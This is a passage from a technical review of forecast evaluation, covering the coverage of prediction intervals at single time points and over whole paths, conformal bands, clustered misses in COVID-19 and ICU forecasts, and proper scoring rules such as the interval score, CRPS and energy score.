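If the hazard rises because the agent gradually loses track of its work, starting afresh halfway through could help. If the hazard is constant, starting afresh would make no difference, and if it falls, starting afresh could make failure more likely.

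Running the agent twice on the same tasks provides a different kind of data. For two-hour tasks, each explanation gives a 50% success rate on either run, but they differ in how often both runs succeed:

| Hazard within a task | Both runs succeed | Second run succeeds if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, equal difficulty | 25% | 50% |
| Constant, varied difficulty | 33% | 67% |
| Rising, more varied difficulty | 41% | 83% |

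With 500 two-hour tasks, the standard error of the share with two successes is about two percentage points, so the results would usually distinguish between these three explanations.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. First, runs on the same task must be independent given its difficulty, which fails if a temporary fault in the test environment affects several runs. Second, the analyst must assume how the hazard changes within a task and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Without the second assumption, repeated runs show how much tasks of a given length differ, but not when the agent tends to fail during them. Recording the time of each fatal mistake would help show when failures occur. A patient's survival can't be observed twice, so the patient's own hazard remains partly a matter of assumption even when the survival curve is correct for patients with the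 same covariates as a group.

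## Coverage of trajectories at single time points and over whole paths

A trajectory forecast includes many predictions for each patient, so its coverage can be measured in several ways. Suppose a model predicts a patient's test score at 24 monthly visits, with a 90% interval for each visit. Pointwise coverage is the share of patients whose score at a given visit falls inside its interval. Simultaneous coverage is the share of patients whose 24 scores all fall inside their intervals. Summary coverage is the share of patients for whom one quantity calculated from the path, such as the average score or the number of months spent in hospital, falls inside the interval predicted for that quantity.

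### Why correct intervals can miss most paths

Suppose each interval has exactly 90% pointwise coverage. On average, 2.4 of a patient's 24 scores then fall outside their intervals (24 × 0.1), but simultaneous coverage, the share of patients whose scores all fall inside, depends on how the errors at different visits are related. If the errors are independent, simultaneous coverage is 0.9^24, or 8%. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 90%, because 10% of patients have scores outside the interval at every visit and the rest never do. Real patients' errors are usually somewhere in between. If a patient's error stays the same for six months at a time and then changes to a new, independent value, simultaneous coverage is 0.9^4, or 66%.

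The same uncertainty affects the probability of any event that depends on the whole path. A doctor might want to know how likely a patient's score is to rise above its interval at least once in the two years. The probability is 5% at each visit, but over 24 visits it is 71% if the errors are independent and 5% if they are perfectly correlated. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that forecasts for separate time points cannot determine such probabilities, because infinitely many joint distributions are consistent with the same forecasts.

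Intervals that are correct at each time point can be too wide for an average over the path. Suppose the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, so each 90% interval extends 1.645 either side of the prediction. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends over the 24 time points gives an interval of ±1.645 for the average score, which is correct if the errors are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, the average error has a standard deviation of 1/√24, or 0.20, and the correct interval is ±0.34. The averaged interval is then almost five times too wide and has nearly 100% coverage.

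A model that samples whole futures avoids these problems if it gets the dependence between time points right. The energy score, a scoring rule for whole paths, takes this dependence into account. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed foundation models for time series, which are large models trained on many series so that they can forecast new ones. Two-thirds produced only single-value forecasts or a separate distribution for each time step, rather than sampling whole futures.

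### Building a band for the whole path

A simultaneous band is a set of intervals wide enough to contain the whole path with the stated probability. The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for testing many groups, divides the permitted 10% chance of a miss equally among the 24 visits. Each visit is allowed a 0.42% chance and so gets a 99.58% interval. The probability of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so simultaneous coverage is at least 90% however the errors are related. When the errors are correlated, the band is wider than it needs to be. The table shows this for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, where the Bonferroni band is ±2.87 in every row.

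| Errors | Whole-path coverage of ±1.645 | Half-width needed for 90% | Whole-path coverage of Bonferroni band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent at each visit | 8% | 2.85 | 90.5% |
| Constant for six months at a time | 66% | 2.23 | 98.3% |
| Constant for all 24 visits | 90% | 1.645 | 99.6% |

Bonferroni also requires many held-out patients when the analyst sets the widths by split conformal prediction, because a 99.58% interval is infinite with fewer than 239 of them.

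A method based on the largest error along each path adapts to the correlation and needs less data:

1. Estimate the typical size of the errors, s_h, at each time point h, using data that the calibration will not use.
2. For each held-out patient i, calculate the largest scaled error, R_i = max over h of |Y_ih − μ_ih| / s_h, where μ_ih is the prediction.
3. Sort these values and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
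4. Give a new patient the band μ_h ± q × s_h.

A path lies inside the band exactly when its largest scaled error is at most q. Each path therefore has one score, and the conformal guarantee applies to it as it does to a single outcome. The paths must be exchangeable, but the visits within a path can depend on each other in any way. Nine held-out patients are enough for a finite 90% band, although coverage would then vary widely between calibration samples. Errors usually grow with time, so without scaling, late visits would determine q and the band would be needlessly wide at the start.

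Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe a version that replaces the held-out patients with futures sampled from the model. The resulting band contains 90% of the model's own samples, which is no guarantee about real paths, so they recommend checking it on held-out data. The check is a count of complete paths:

(1/n) Σ 1{L_ih ≤ Y_ih ≤ U_ih for every h}.

Each patient contributes one hit or miss, so with independent patients the binomial margin of error needs no correction for repeated visits.

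*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) uses a prediction region other than a band. The region includes every path whose squared scaled errors have a small enough average. With 24 independent normal errors, a 90% region of this kind would include a path that was 5.8 standard deviations off at one visit if it was exactly right at the other 23. A band with the same coverage allows at most 2.85 standard deviations at any visit, so it is more useful to a doctor who needs limits for each visit.

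Calibration is harder if all the forecasts come from one long series. A series of 1,000 days contains 977 stretches of 24 days, but at most 41 that don't overlap. He and Yang study series whose behaviour is stable over time and whose values depend less on each other the further apart they are. With n scores, each using D + 1 consecutive days, their bound on the coverage error includes a term proportional to √(D/n). They prove that no calibration method can improve on the bound's overall rate for all scoring rules with the same D, although some rules are easier to calibrate than others.

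### A test on 96-step forecasts

Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Forecast*, measured pointwise and whole-path coverage on real series. They applied six existing forecasting models to six data sets, including electricity and weather measurements. For each forecast, they generated many alternative versions and combined them into one prediction. They set 90% conformal widths separately for each of the 96 steps, and also from the largest error over all 96. The table gives average widths in standard deviations of the data.

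| Error scale | Pointwise coverage | Width | Whole-path coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 89.8% | 2.13 | 88.5% | 4.92 |
| Estimated for each forecast | 89.8% | 2.28 | 90.1% | 5.88 |

The intervals covering whole paths were 2.3 to 2.6 times as wide as the pointwise intervals. If the errors were normal and their scales correctly estimated, about twice the width would be enough, even if all 96 errors were independent. The real errors therefore probably had heavier tails, or the method estimated their scales poorly. The pointwise intervals would contain a whole path only about once in 25,000 forecasts if the errors were independent, and more often if they were positively correlated.

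The second band had 1.6 percentage points more coverage but was 20% wider, and coverage alone is not enough to judge whether that is worthwhile. Each band covers the path of only one variable, so in a data set with several variables, the probability that all the paths stay inside their bands is usually lower. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual conformal guarantee may not hold for these series because of the dependence between time points.

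### Misses that cluster in time

The pointwise coverage of 89.8% for the constant scale is an average over data sets. Coverage for individual pairs of model and data set ranged from 84.3% to 95.5%. All six models had about 95% coverage on one set of electricity transformer data and 84–88% on another.

Averaging over forecast steps can likewise hide intervals that don't widen enough with time. Plotting coverage against the forecast step would reveal this.

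Averaging over dates can hide a run of misses. Suppose a hospital forecasts the next day's admissions for 360 days and 36 outcomes fall outside the 90% intervals. That is the expected number, but all 36 could fall on consecutive days during an influenza outbreak. To find such runs, let Z_t be 1 for a hit on day t and 0 for a miss, and calculate the worst coverage over a moving window of w days:

W = min over t of (Z_t + Z_(t+1) + … + Z_(t+w−1)) / w.

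With a 30-day window, the hospital's worst coverage is 0%.

Like the worst of twenty subgroups, the worst window has low coverage partly by chance. If each day's interval independently has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the worst 30-day window in a year usually has six to eight misses, or 73–80% coverage. An analyst can estimate this range by shuffling the year's hits and misses many times and recording the worst window's coverage each time.

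Shuffling is a fair comparison for next-day forecasts, because a correct model's hits are then independent. Forecasts further ahead can miss in runs even if the model is correct. For example, a surprise on Tuesday affects the errors of both the forecast made on Sunday for Wednesday and the one made on Monday for Thursday. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) cites a result that errors of the best forecasts h steps ahead approximately follow a moving average of order h − 1, so errors less than h steps apart can be correlated. The analyst can keep only every h-th forecast, or simulate hits from the model to see what runs to expect.

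Adaptive conformal inference tries to correct runs of misses as they happen. After each outcome, it updates the miss rate used to set the intervals:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 or 0 and γ is a chosen step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens later intervals, and a hit raises it by 0.1 points. Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches 10% for any series. This guarantee is for the average over dates, though, so it allows runs of misses.

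El Halabi and Brandt study forecasts whose outcomes arrive late. If a hospital makes daily forecasts 14 days ahead and admissions suddenly jump, the first miss comes too late to widen 14 of the intervals already issued. The updates also split into 14 separate sequences, each using every fourteenth outcome. With the settings above, the usual worst-case bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target after 9,100 next-day forecasts. Applying the bound to each of the 14 sequences raises that number to about 127,000. Coverage usually settles much faster, but the guarantee is of little practical use for a pandemic that lasts a few hundred days.

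### Early COVID-19 forecasts

Forecasts from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic are an example of clustered misses. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) published daily death forecasts for each US state. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared the 95% intervals with the reported deaths. The table shows next-day forecasts for selected dates. IHME changed the model several times in April and made a major revision in early May.

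| Date | Inside the interval | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 30 | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| March 31 | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| April 1 | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| April 2 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| April 4 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| April 17 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| May 2 | 45% | 47% | 8% |

On the first four dates, the intervals contained 24% to 49% of state death counts. Averaged over those dates, the misses were nearly balanced, with 32% of counts below the intervals and 35% above. But on March 30 most misses were below the intervals, and on March 31 most were above, so many states had errors in the same direction on the same day. More recent forecasts were not reliably better. For April 1, intervals issued three days ahead had 43% coverage, while those issued one day ahead had 24%.

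Marchant and colleagues treat coverage below 88% as significantly too low, using a binomial test that assumes states are independent. Errors shared across states make this margin too narrow, for the same reason that repeated visits require clustered standard errors. But no matter how correlated the states' errors were, correct 95% intervals would miss more than half of the states on fewer than 10% of days. The intervals in the study missed more than half of the states on each of the first four dates.

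Coverage improved in April largely because the intervals became much wider, while the point forecasts did not improve. The May revision narrowed the intervals again, and coverage fell to 45% for next-day forecasts and 23% for forecasts three days ahead. At three days ahead, 71% of death counts were below the interval. Next-day coverage averaged 64% over all 11 forecast dates, but it was at most 49% on five dates and at least 74% on the other six. The worst window of four consecutive forecast dates had 33% coverage.

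Altieri, Barter and colleagues (2020), in *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts*, set each county's next interval using the largest relative error of the past five days. If those five errors and the future error are exchangeable, the future error is the largest with probability one in six, so coverage is at least 83%. Each interval still applies to a single day, because they take the largest error over past forecasts, not along a future path.

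For cumulative deaths seven days ahead, average coverage was about 96% over all counties, but 88% in counties with at least 10 deaths. Many of the other counties had few or no deaths, so their counts were easy to cover. During the first 30-day evaluation period, coverage was below 80% in 198 of more than 3,100 counties. Many of the worst-hit of these 198 had a sudden jump in recorded deaths, perhaps from a backlog. Philadelphia, for instance, recorded 2 new deaths between April 28 and May 3 and then 201 on May 4. Such a jump can cause several misses in a row, because forecasts already issued for the following days are also too low.

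### Simulated paths in intensive care

Simulated paths can be unrealistic even after an analyst corrects coverage at single time points. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV hospital records. The model uses a patient's history to predict measurements and events at a chosen later time. To simulate a path, they sample from these predictions, add the result to the patient's history and repeat.

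At 72 hours, the model's 80% intervals for 14 variables contained 65.5% of the values. Li and colleagues recalibrated the predictions on validation data without retraining the network, and pointwise coverage, averaged over the 14 variables, rose to 81.4%.

They then simulated 16 recalibrated paths of 14 days for each of 670 test patients.

| Over 14 days | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay in intensive care | 2.92 days | 2.80 days |
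| Patients starting respiratory support | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| Patients starting circulatory support | 42.7% | 27.3% |
| Patient-hours on both kinds of support | 0.63% | 1.16% |
| Length of respiratory episodes with a recorded stop | 20.6 hours | 38.7 hours |

The average stay was nearly right, but too many simulated patients started support. The number of times each patient started circulatory support varied too little between simulated patients. The logarithm of the ratio of simulated to observed variance was −1.31, with a 95% interval from −1.67 to −0.89. If this is a natural logarithm, the simulated variance was 27% of the observed variance. For respiratory support, the two variances were almost equal.

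More simulated than real patients started circulatory support, yet the variance was lower in the simulation. The real group therefore probably included patients with repeated episodes, which the simulation rarely reproduced. A prediction interval for the number of episodes, computed from these paths, could be too narrow for such patients even if every 72-hour interval has the right coverage. The Alzheimer's model discussed earlier had a similar problem. Its biomarker intervals had close to nominal coverage, but its simulated paths reached dementia too early.

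Because of these faults, a hospital that used the simulated paths to plan staffing for circulatory support could overestimate how many patients will start it and underestimate how much a few patients will need. An analyst could check for the faults by calculating a prediction interval for each patient's number of episodes and counting how often the intervals contain the actual number.

### Days alive out of hospital

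Censoring makes coverage of a summary harder to measure, because the patient may leave the study before the summary is complete. Sometimes the analyst can already tell by then whether the summary will fall inside the interval. Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, calls the earliest time at which this is certain the coverage determining time.

In Mao's example, the outcome is the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital over 365 days. After t days, the final total is at least the number of such days so far and at most that number plus the remaining 365 − t. Each day out of hospital raises the lower limit by one, each day in hospital lowers the upper limit by one, and death fixes the total at the number reached so far.

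The patient in the example dies on day 330 after 270 days at home. Suppose the prediction interval is 140 to 340 days. By day 170, the patient has spent 140 days at home and 30 in hospital, so the final total must be between 140 and 335, which is inside the interval. The analyst can therefore record a hit even if the patient leaves the study the next day. If the interval were 100 to 200 days instead, the analyst could record a miss around day 230, when the patient's days at home pass 200.

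To estimate coverage, Mao adapts inverse probability of censoring weighting. Let V_i be the coverage determining time for patient i, let R_i be 1 if the patient was still under observation then and 0 if not, and let H_i be 1 for a hit. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ R_i H_i / G(V_i | X_i),

where G is the probability of remaining uncensored until that time. The standard method requires follow-up until death or day 365, so it excludes some patients whose result is already certain and gives larger weights to the rest.

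The gain in precision can be large. Suppose censoring occurs at a constant rate that would remove half the patients by day 365, and every hit is like the example. The standard method would need follow-up to day 330 and weight each observed hit by 1.87, while Mao's method would need follow-up only to day 170 and weight each observed hit by 1.38. With 1,000 patients and 90% coverage, the standard error would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 percentage points.

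For patients censored before the result is certain, Mao also models the probability that they would have been hits, given their history so far. This makes the estimate doubly robust, like the estimators described earlier for survival times. In Mao's simulations, using partial histories this way gave narrower prediction intervals at comparable coverage. Mao also applied the method to days in and out of hospital in HF-ACTION, a heart failure trial.

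The fixed horizon makes it possible to check both ends of an interval, as long as some patients with each set of covariates are followed for the whole period. Mao's method assumes that censoring is independent given only the baseline covariates, so unlike Wang and colleagues' weights, it can't account for changes during follow-up that make patients leave the study.

### A trajectory that happens once

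An analyst can count how often prediction intervals contain the outcome across many patients, but some trajectories happen only once. One example is the growth in the "time horizon" of successive AI models, which is estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

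Different growth shapes can fit such a series about equally well and give very different forecasts. Suppose an analyst measures the horizons of 12 models released at equal intervals over three years, with a random error whose standard deviation is half a doubling. One curve assumes a constant two doublings a year and reaches 10 hours at the end of the data. Another assumes that growth speeds up steadily, from 1.1 doublings a year at the start to 2.9 at the end. Over the three years, the curves never differ by more than 0.41 doublings, which is less than the standard deviation of the measurement error.

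Two years later, they differ by a factor of more than ten:

| Assumed growth | Central forecast | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 160 hours | 50 to 510 hours |
| Steadily rising rate | 1,700 hours | 540 to 5,400 hours |

The two intervals don't overlap. Each allows for measurement error and for uncertainty about the curve's position and slope, but assumes its growth shape is correct. More tasks would reduce the measurement error and help the analyst choose between these two shapes, but other shapes could still agree over the past three years and diverge later.

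After the two years, each interval will have either contained the outcome or missed it. Suppose one method's 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time and another's only 60% of the time. A hit is about 1.6 times as likely with the first method, so it is weak evidence of which method is being used. A miss is eight times as likely with the second method, which makes it stronger evidence, but one miss is not enough to estimate coverage.

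The analyst can also fit each curve to only the data available at earlier dates and compare its forecasts with what came next. If fitting needs a year of data, three years allow only one two-year test. Starting the forecasts a month apart would give more tests, but those tests would share most of their outcomes. They would also show only how well each growth shape had performed so far, and a shape can work for years before growth changes.

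Another option is to test the method on many other series, such as the past progress of other technologies. This can estimate coverage for those series. To apply the estimate to AI time horizons, the analyst has to assume that their future growth will resemble that of the other technologies, and can't confirm this in advance from the single time-horizon series.

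## Scoring rules that judge coverage and width together

Neither coverage nor average width measures both how often intervals miss and how wide they are. A scoring rule accounts for both by giving each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. The analyst averages the penalties over the test cases and prefers the model with the lower average.

### What makes a score proper

A penalty is only useful if forecasters can't lower it by stating something they don't believe. Suppose outcomes follow a distribution Q, and let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for a forecaster who states the distribution P. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a scoring rule is proper if

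S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

for every P and Q, so that no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. An early example is the Brier score from 1950, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if not.

Distance from nominal coverage is not a proper scoring rule, because a useless forecast can score better than the correct one. With 100 patients and a nominal level of 90%, a forecaster who gives every patient the correct interval will usually see slightly more or fewer than 90 outcomes fall inside the intervals, and coverage will be 2.4 percentage points away from 90% on average. Giving 90 patients the whole number line and the other ten an empty set always produces exactly 90% coverage, so the distance is zero.

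### The interval score

For a central interval from L to U at nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is the width plus 2/α times the distance of any miss:

IS = (U − L) + (2/α) × max(L − Y, 0) + (2/α) × max(Y − U, 0).

For a 90% interval, the multiplier is 20. On the exponential survival curve with a 12-month median, the central 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 51.9 months. If a patient dies at 30 months, the score is 51, the width of the interval. If a patient dies at 60 months, 8.1 months past the upper limit, the score is 51 + 20 × 8.1 = 213.

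The multiplier makes the score proper for central intervals. Let F be the true cumulative distribution, and suppose the forecaster raises the upper end u by a tiny amount. The interval becomes wider by that amount for every patient, and the penalty falls by 2/α times that amount for the share 1 − F(u) of patients whose outcomes are above u. The expected score therefore changes at the rate

1 − (2/α)(1 − F(u)),

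which is zero when 1 − F(u) = α/2. Below this point the rate is negative, so raising u helps, and above it the rate is positive, so raising u hurts. The best upper end is therefore the 1 − α/2 quantile. For the lower end l, the rate is −1 + (2/α)F(l), and the best choice is the α/2 quantile. With 90% intervals, extra width is worthwhile as long as more than 5% of outcomes lie beyond that end.

The table shows the score for the clinic with equal numbers of stable and unstable patients, whose outcomes have standard deviations of 1 and 3, respectively.

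| Intervals | Stable | Unstable | Average width | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 7.70 | 90% | 10.53 |
| Correct for each group | ±1.645 | ±4.935 | 6.58 | 90% | 8.25 |
| Narrowest on average | ±2.04 | ±4.22 | 6.27 | 90% | 8.58 |

The intervals in the last row have the smallest average width possible with 90% coverage overall. They are narrower than the correct intervals for unstable patients, for whom raising coverage takes more width, and wider for stable patients. Coverage is 84% for unstable patients and 96% for stable patients. An analyst comparing average widths at equal coverage would choose these intervals over the correct ones, but the correct ones have the lowest interval score.

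A test with 100 patients can detect the fault in the shared interval. The difference between the scores of the shared and correct intervals for the same patient has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so the mean difference over 100 patients has a standard error of 0.57. The expected difference of 2.3 is about four standard errors. Unlike overall coverage, the score remains informative after conformal calibration.

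Other kinds of interval need a different penalty. On the exponential curve, the highest-density interval is shorter than the central one and just as correct, but its expected interval score is worse, at 74.5 compared with 68.7. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) gives a version of the score for an interval between any two quantile levels α₁ and α₂, with penalty multipliers of 1/α₁ for outcomes below the interval and 1/(1 − α₂) for outcomes above it. The analyst has to fix the levels before seeing the outcomes.

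### From one interval to a whole distribution

A one-sided bound is a single quantile, and the score for a quantile is the pinball loss. If q is the predicted quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ(Y − q) if Y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − Y) if Y is below it.

For a 90% lower prediction bound, τ is 0.1. A patient who outlives the bound by ten months adds 1 to the pinball loss, and one who dies a month before it adds 0.9. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two endpoints.

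The weighted interval score (WIS) extends this to many intervals. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined predictions from many research teams, collected each forecast of deaths as 23 quantiles. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) defines the WIS as twice the average pinball loss over these quantiles.

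With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{Y ≤ x})² dx,

where F is now the predicted cumulative distribution. At each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is at or below x. An equivalent formula suits models that sample possible futures:

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, and the second corrects for the forecast's own spread. If the forecast is a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

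The logarithmic score is −log p(Y), where p is the predicted density and Y is the actual outcome. It depends only on the density at Y, while the CRPS also depends on how close the rest of the predicted probability is to Y. Ray and colleagues considered neither score suitable for the Hub's forecasts, because those forecasts are lists of quantiles, which don't give a density or a full cumulative distribution.

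### Tails, outliers and units

These scores all rank the true distribution best, but they can rank two wrong forecasts differently. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these differences remain even with unlimited data. The table shows an example for outcomes that follow a standard normal distribution.

| Predicted standard deviation | Coverage of 90% interval | Interval score | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
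|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 90% | 4.13 | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 6.27 | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 6.58 | 0.656 | 1.74 |

The narrow forecast is better by the interval score and the CRPS, and the wide one is better by the logarithmic score. The rankings differ because of outcomes far from the centre, where the narrow forecast has very little density.

A single outlier can dominate an average logarithmic score. For a standard normal forecast, moving the outcome from 5 to 10 raises the CRPS from 4.4 to 9.4 and the 90% interval score from 70 to 170, so both grow in proportion to the extra distance. The logarithmic score rises from 13 to 51. The logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast assigns zero density to the outcome that occurs.

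The CRPS has the opposite weakness, because it hardly changes when a forecast is wrong about rare events. Suppose one patient in 1,000 survives past ten years, but a model predicts one in a million. At the ten-year threshold, this error raises the expected Brier score by only a millionth, but it raises the expected logarithmic score for the same yes-or-no event by 0.006, thousands of times as much.

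At the clinic, a model that predicts the pooled distribution for everyone has a CRPS only 6% higher than that of the correct forecasts, but its 90% interval score is 28% higher. The CRPS gap is smaller because the CRPS averages over all quantile levels, and the pooled forecast does as well as the correct ones near the centre, since the median change is zero in both groups. The difference in expected logarithmic score is 0.19, which is the information loss that Cotton calculates.

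Converting survival times from months to days multiplies the interval score, pinball loss, WIS and CRPS by about 30. It adds the same constant, 3.4, to every logarithmic score, so differences between models' logarithmic scores stay the same. With the other scores, cases with large outcomes can dominate the average. Allen and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to transform the outcome and both ends of the interval, for example by taking logarithms. On the log scale, width and misses measure ratios, so overshooting by 10% counts the same for a patient who lives three months as for one who lives three years.

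Another remedy is to compare each model with a baseline. For each pair of models, Ray and colleagues take the ratio of their mean WIS on the forecasts that both submitted. They then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios and rescale the results so that a simple baseline, which carries the latest count forward with growing uncertainty, gets 1. A relative WIS below 1 means that the model did better than the baseline, although the largest states still count most in the averages.

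### Splitting the interval score

A poor interval score can come from intervals that are misleading or from intervals that are honest but uninformative. Allen and colleagues separate these faults by splitting the average score into three parts:

average interval score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of the best single interval for everyone. At the 90% level, that interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of all outcomes. To find miscalibration and discrimination, the analyst recalibrates the forecasts by replacing each issued interval with the correct quantiles for the cases that received it. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated intervals score than the single interval.

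The next table splits the score at the clinic for three sets of intervals, all with 90% coverage overall.

| Stable | Unstable | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3.85 | ±3.85 | 10.53 | 0 | 0 | 10.53 |
| ±1.645 | ±4.935 | 8.25 | 0 | 2.28 | 10.53 |
| ±10 | ±3.85 | 16.68 | 8.43 | 2.28 | 10.53 |

Intervals of ±10 for stable patients and ±3.85 for unstable ones have the wrong widths, but they distinguish the groups perfectly, so their discrimination is as good as that of the correct intervals. The shared interval has only 80% coverage for unstable patients, yet its miscalibration is zero because the method checks calibration among patients with the same interval, which here means all patients. The fault appears only as a lack of discrimination. Finding undercoverage in particular kinds of patients still requires checks by group or the classifier-based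 diagnostics described earlier.

Most intervals occur only once, so the correct quantiles for each one are unknown. Allen and colleagues estimate them by isotonic distributional regression, which assumes that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. One interval counts as higher than another if at least one end is higher and neither is lower. Nested intervals have no order, so the regression can't pool information between them. If every interval had the same midpoint and a different width, the regression would fit each outcome exactly, and the whole score would appear as miscalibration. Allen and colleagues recommend at least about 500 cases, with an order between most pairs of intervals.

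They tested the method on 1,000 cases from the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. The ideal forecaster, who sees the daily mean μ, had an interval score of 4.23, and the unfocused forecaster had 4.56. A forecaster who sees μ but is always one unit too high or too low had 6.55, worse than the 5.92 of the forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution. The biased forecaster scored worse because, in the split, its miscalibration outweighs its discrimination. A forecaster who reverses the sign of μ got no credit for discrimination, although anyone who noticed the reversal could use the forecasts.

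Allen and colleagues also compared eight methods on real data about pupils' test results, bicycle hire and comments on Facebook posts. The 90% intervals covered between 87% and 91% of outcomes for every method on every data set. On the pupil data, most methods had more miscalibration than discrimination, so giving every pupil the same interval would have scored better.

Estimated miscalibration was above zero for every method, which Allen and colleagues take to suggest that none was conditionally calibrated. This is limited evidence, because the estimate can't be negative and was slightly above zero even for the ideal forecaster in their simulation. The pupil data also had 433 test cases, fewer than they recommend. The large estimates on the 8,190 Facebook posts are more convincing.

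The Facebook data also show why narrow intervals with the right coverage may not be the best ones:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, conformal quantiles | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Neural network, quantiles without conformal step | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |
| Random forest, conformal with local widths | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |
| Ridge regression, conformal | 90% | 3.72 | 12.59 |

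The conformal neural network had the narrowest intervals and exactly the right coverage, but its score was 42% higher than that of the network without the conformal step. Subtracting the width from the score and dividing by 20 times the share of misses gives the average distance of a miss. That distance was about 2.5 for the conformal network and 1.3 for the other. Many posts got no comments, so the lower end of the interval was often zero, and a one-sided interval would have suited these data better.

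### Coverage and score in a COVID-19 comparison

Coverage and score disagreed more sharply in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models and several combinations of them on daily US case counts. The adaptive ensembles give more weight to models that have fitted the recent data well. One version averages the models' predictions, and another draws a model at random for each day. The table shows selected results for 30-day forecasts in the third wave, from July to October 2021.

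| Method | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width (cases per day) | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 88.3% | 1,387,839 | 72,504 |
| Adaptive ensemble, random draws | 87.2% | 293,664 | 34,162 |
| Random walk with drift | 86.1% | 305,852 | 46,664 |
| Linear trend (Holt's method) | 77.8% | 169,014 | 32,192 |
| Adaptive ensemble, averaged | 67.8% | 195,963 | 33,834 |
| Exponential smoothing | 16.7% | 35,643 | 46,453 |

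Exponential growth came closest to 95% coverage, but only with intervals over a million cases wide, and its WIS was the worst of the six. The random walk's coverage was 18 percentage points higher than the averaged ensemble's, yet its WIS was 38% higher.

The averaged ensemble's 95% intervals are still unacceptable because they missed almost a third of outcomes. The WIS is a weak check on that level, since the 95% interval contributes only about 2% of the expected WIS for a correct normal forecast with 23 quantiles. Someone who needs a reliable 95% range would do better with the random-draw ensemble, whose WIS was only 1% higher and whose coverage was 87.2%.

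Models with a similar WIS can also have very different faults. The random walk and exponential smoothing had almost the same score, but their coverage was 86.1% and 16.7%, respectively, and one had intervals more than eight times as wide as the other's.

The ranking may not hold for other waves, because each coverage figure comes from six overlapping 30-day forecasts that include only 80 different days. Across all 12 combinations of wave, training period and forecast length, the random-draw ensemble had the lowest average WIS, but a simple average of the ten models was only 4% worse. Karami and colleagues therefore describe adaptive weighting as a complement to simpler methods.

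### Scores for whole paths

The random-draw ensemble chooses a new model for each day, so a simulated path can jump between an optimistic model and a pessimistic one overnight. The WIS doesn't penalise this, because it scores each day separately. The energy score applies to the whole path. For a forecast that samples paths X and X′ and an observed path Y, it is

ES = E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two paths, treated as points with one coordinate per time point. With one time point it is the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the energy score is strictly proper, so any error in the joint distribution, including wrong dependence over time, makes the expected score worse.

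The variogram score compares differences between time points instead:

VS = Σ w_ij (|Y_i − Y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of time points, and the analyst chooses the weights w_ij and the power p. This score is proper but not strictly proper. Adding the same amount to every value of a predicted path leaves all the differences unchanged, so the score can't detect a constant bias.

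To see how much the scores change when the dependence is wrong, suppose a patient has 24 visits with independent standard normal errors. The table gives the expected scores for a correct forecast and three wrong ones, with p = 1 and the variogram score expressed per pair.

| Forecast | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.43 | 0.73 |
| Errors perfectly correlated across visits | 3.82 | 2.00 |
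| Standard deviation twice the true value | 3.98 | 2.00 |
| Mean too high by 1 at every visit | 4.98 | 0.73 |

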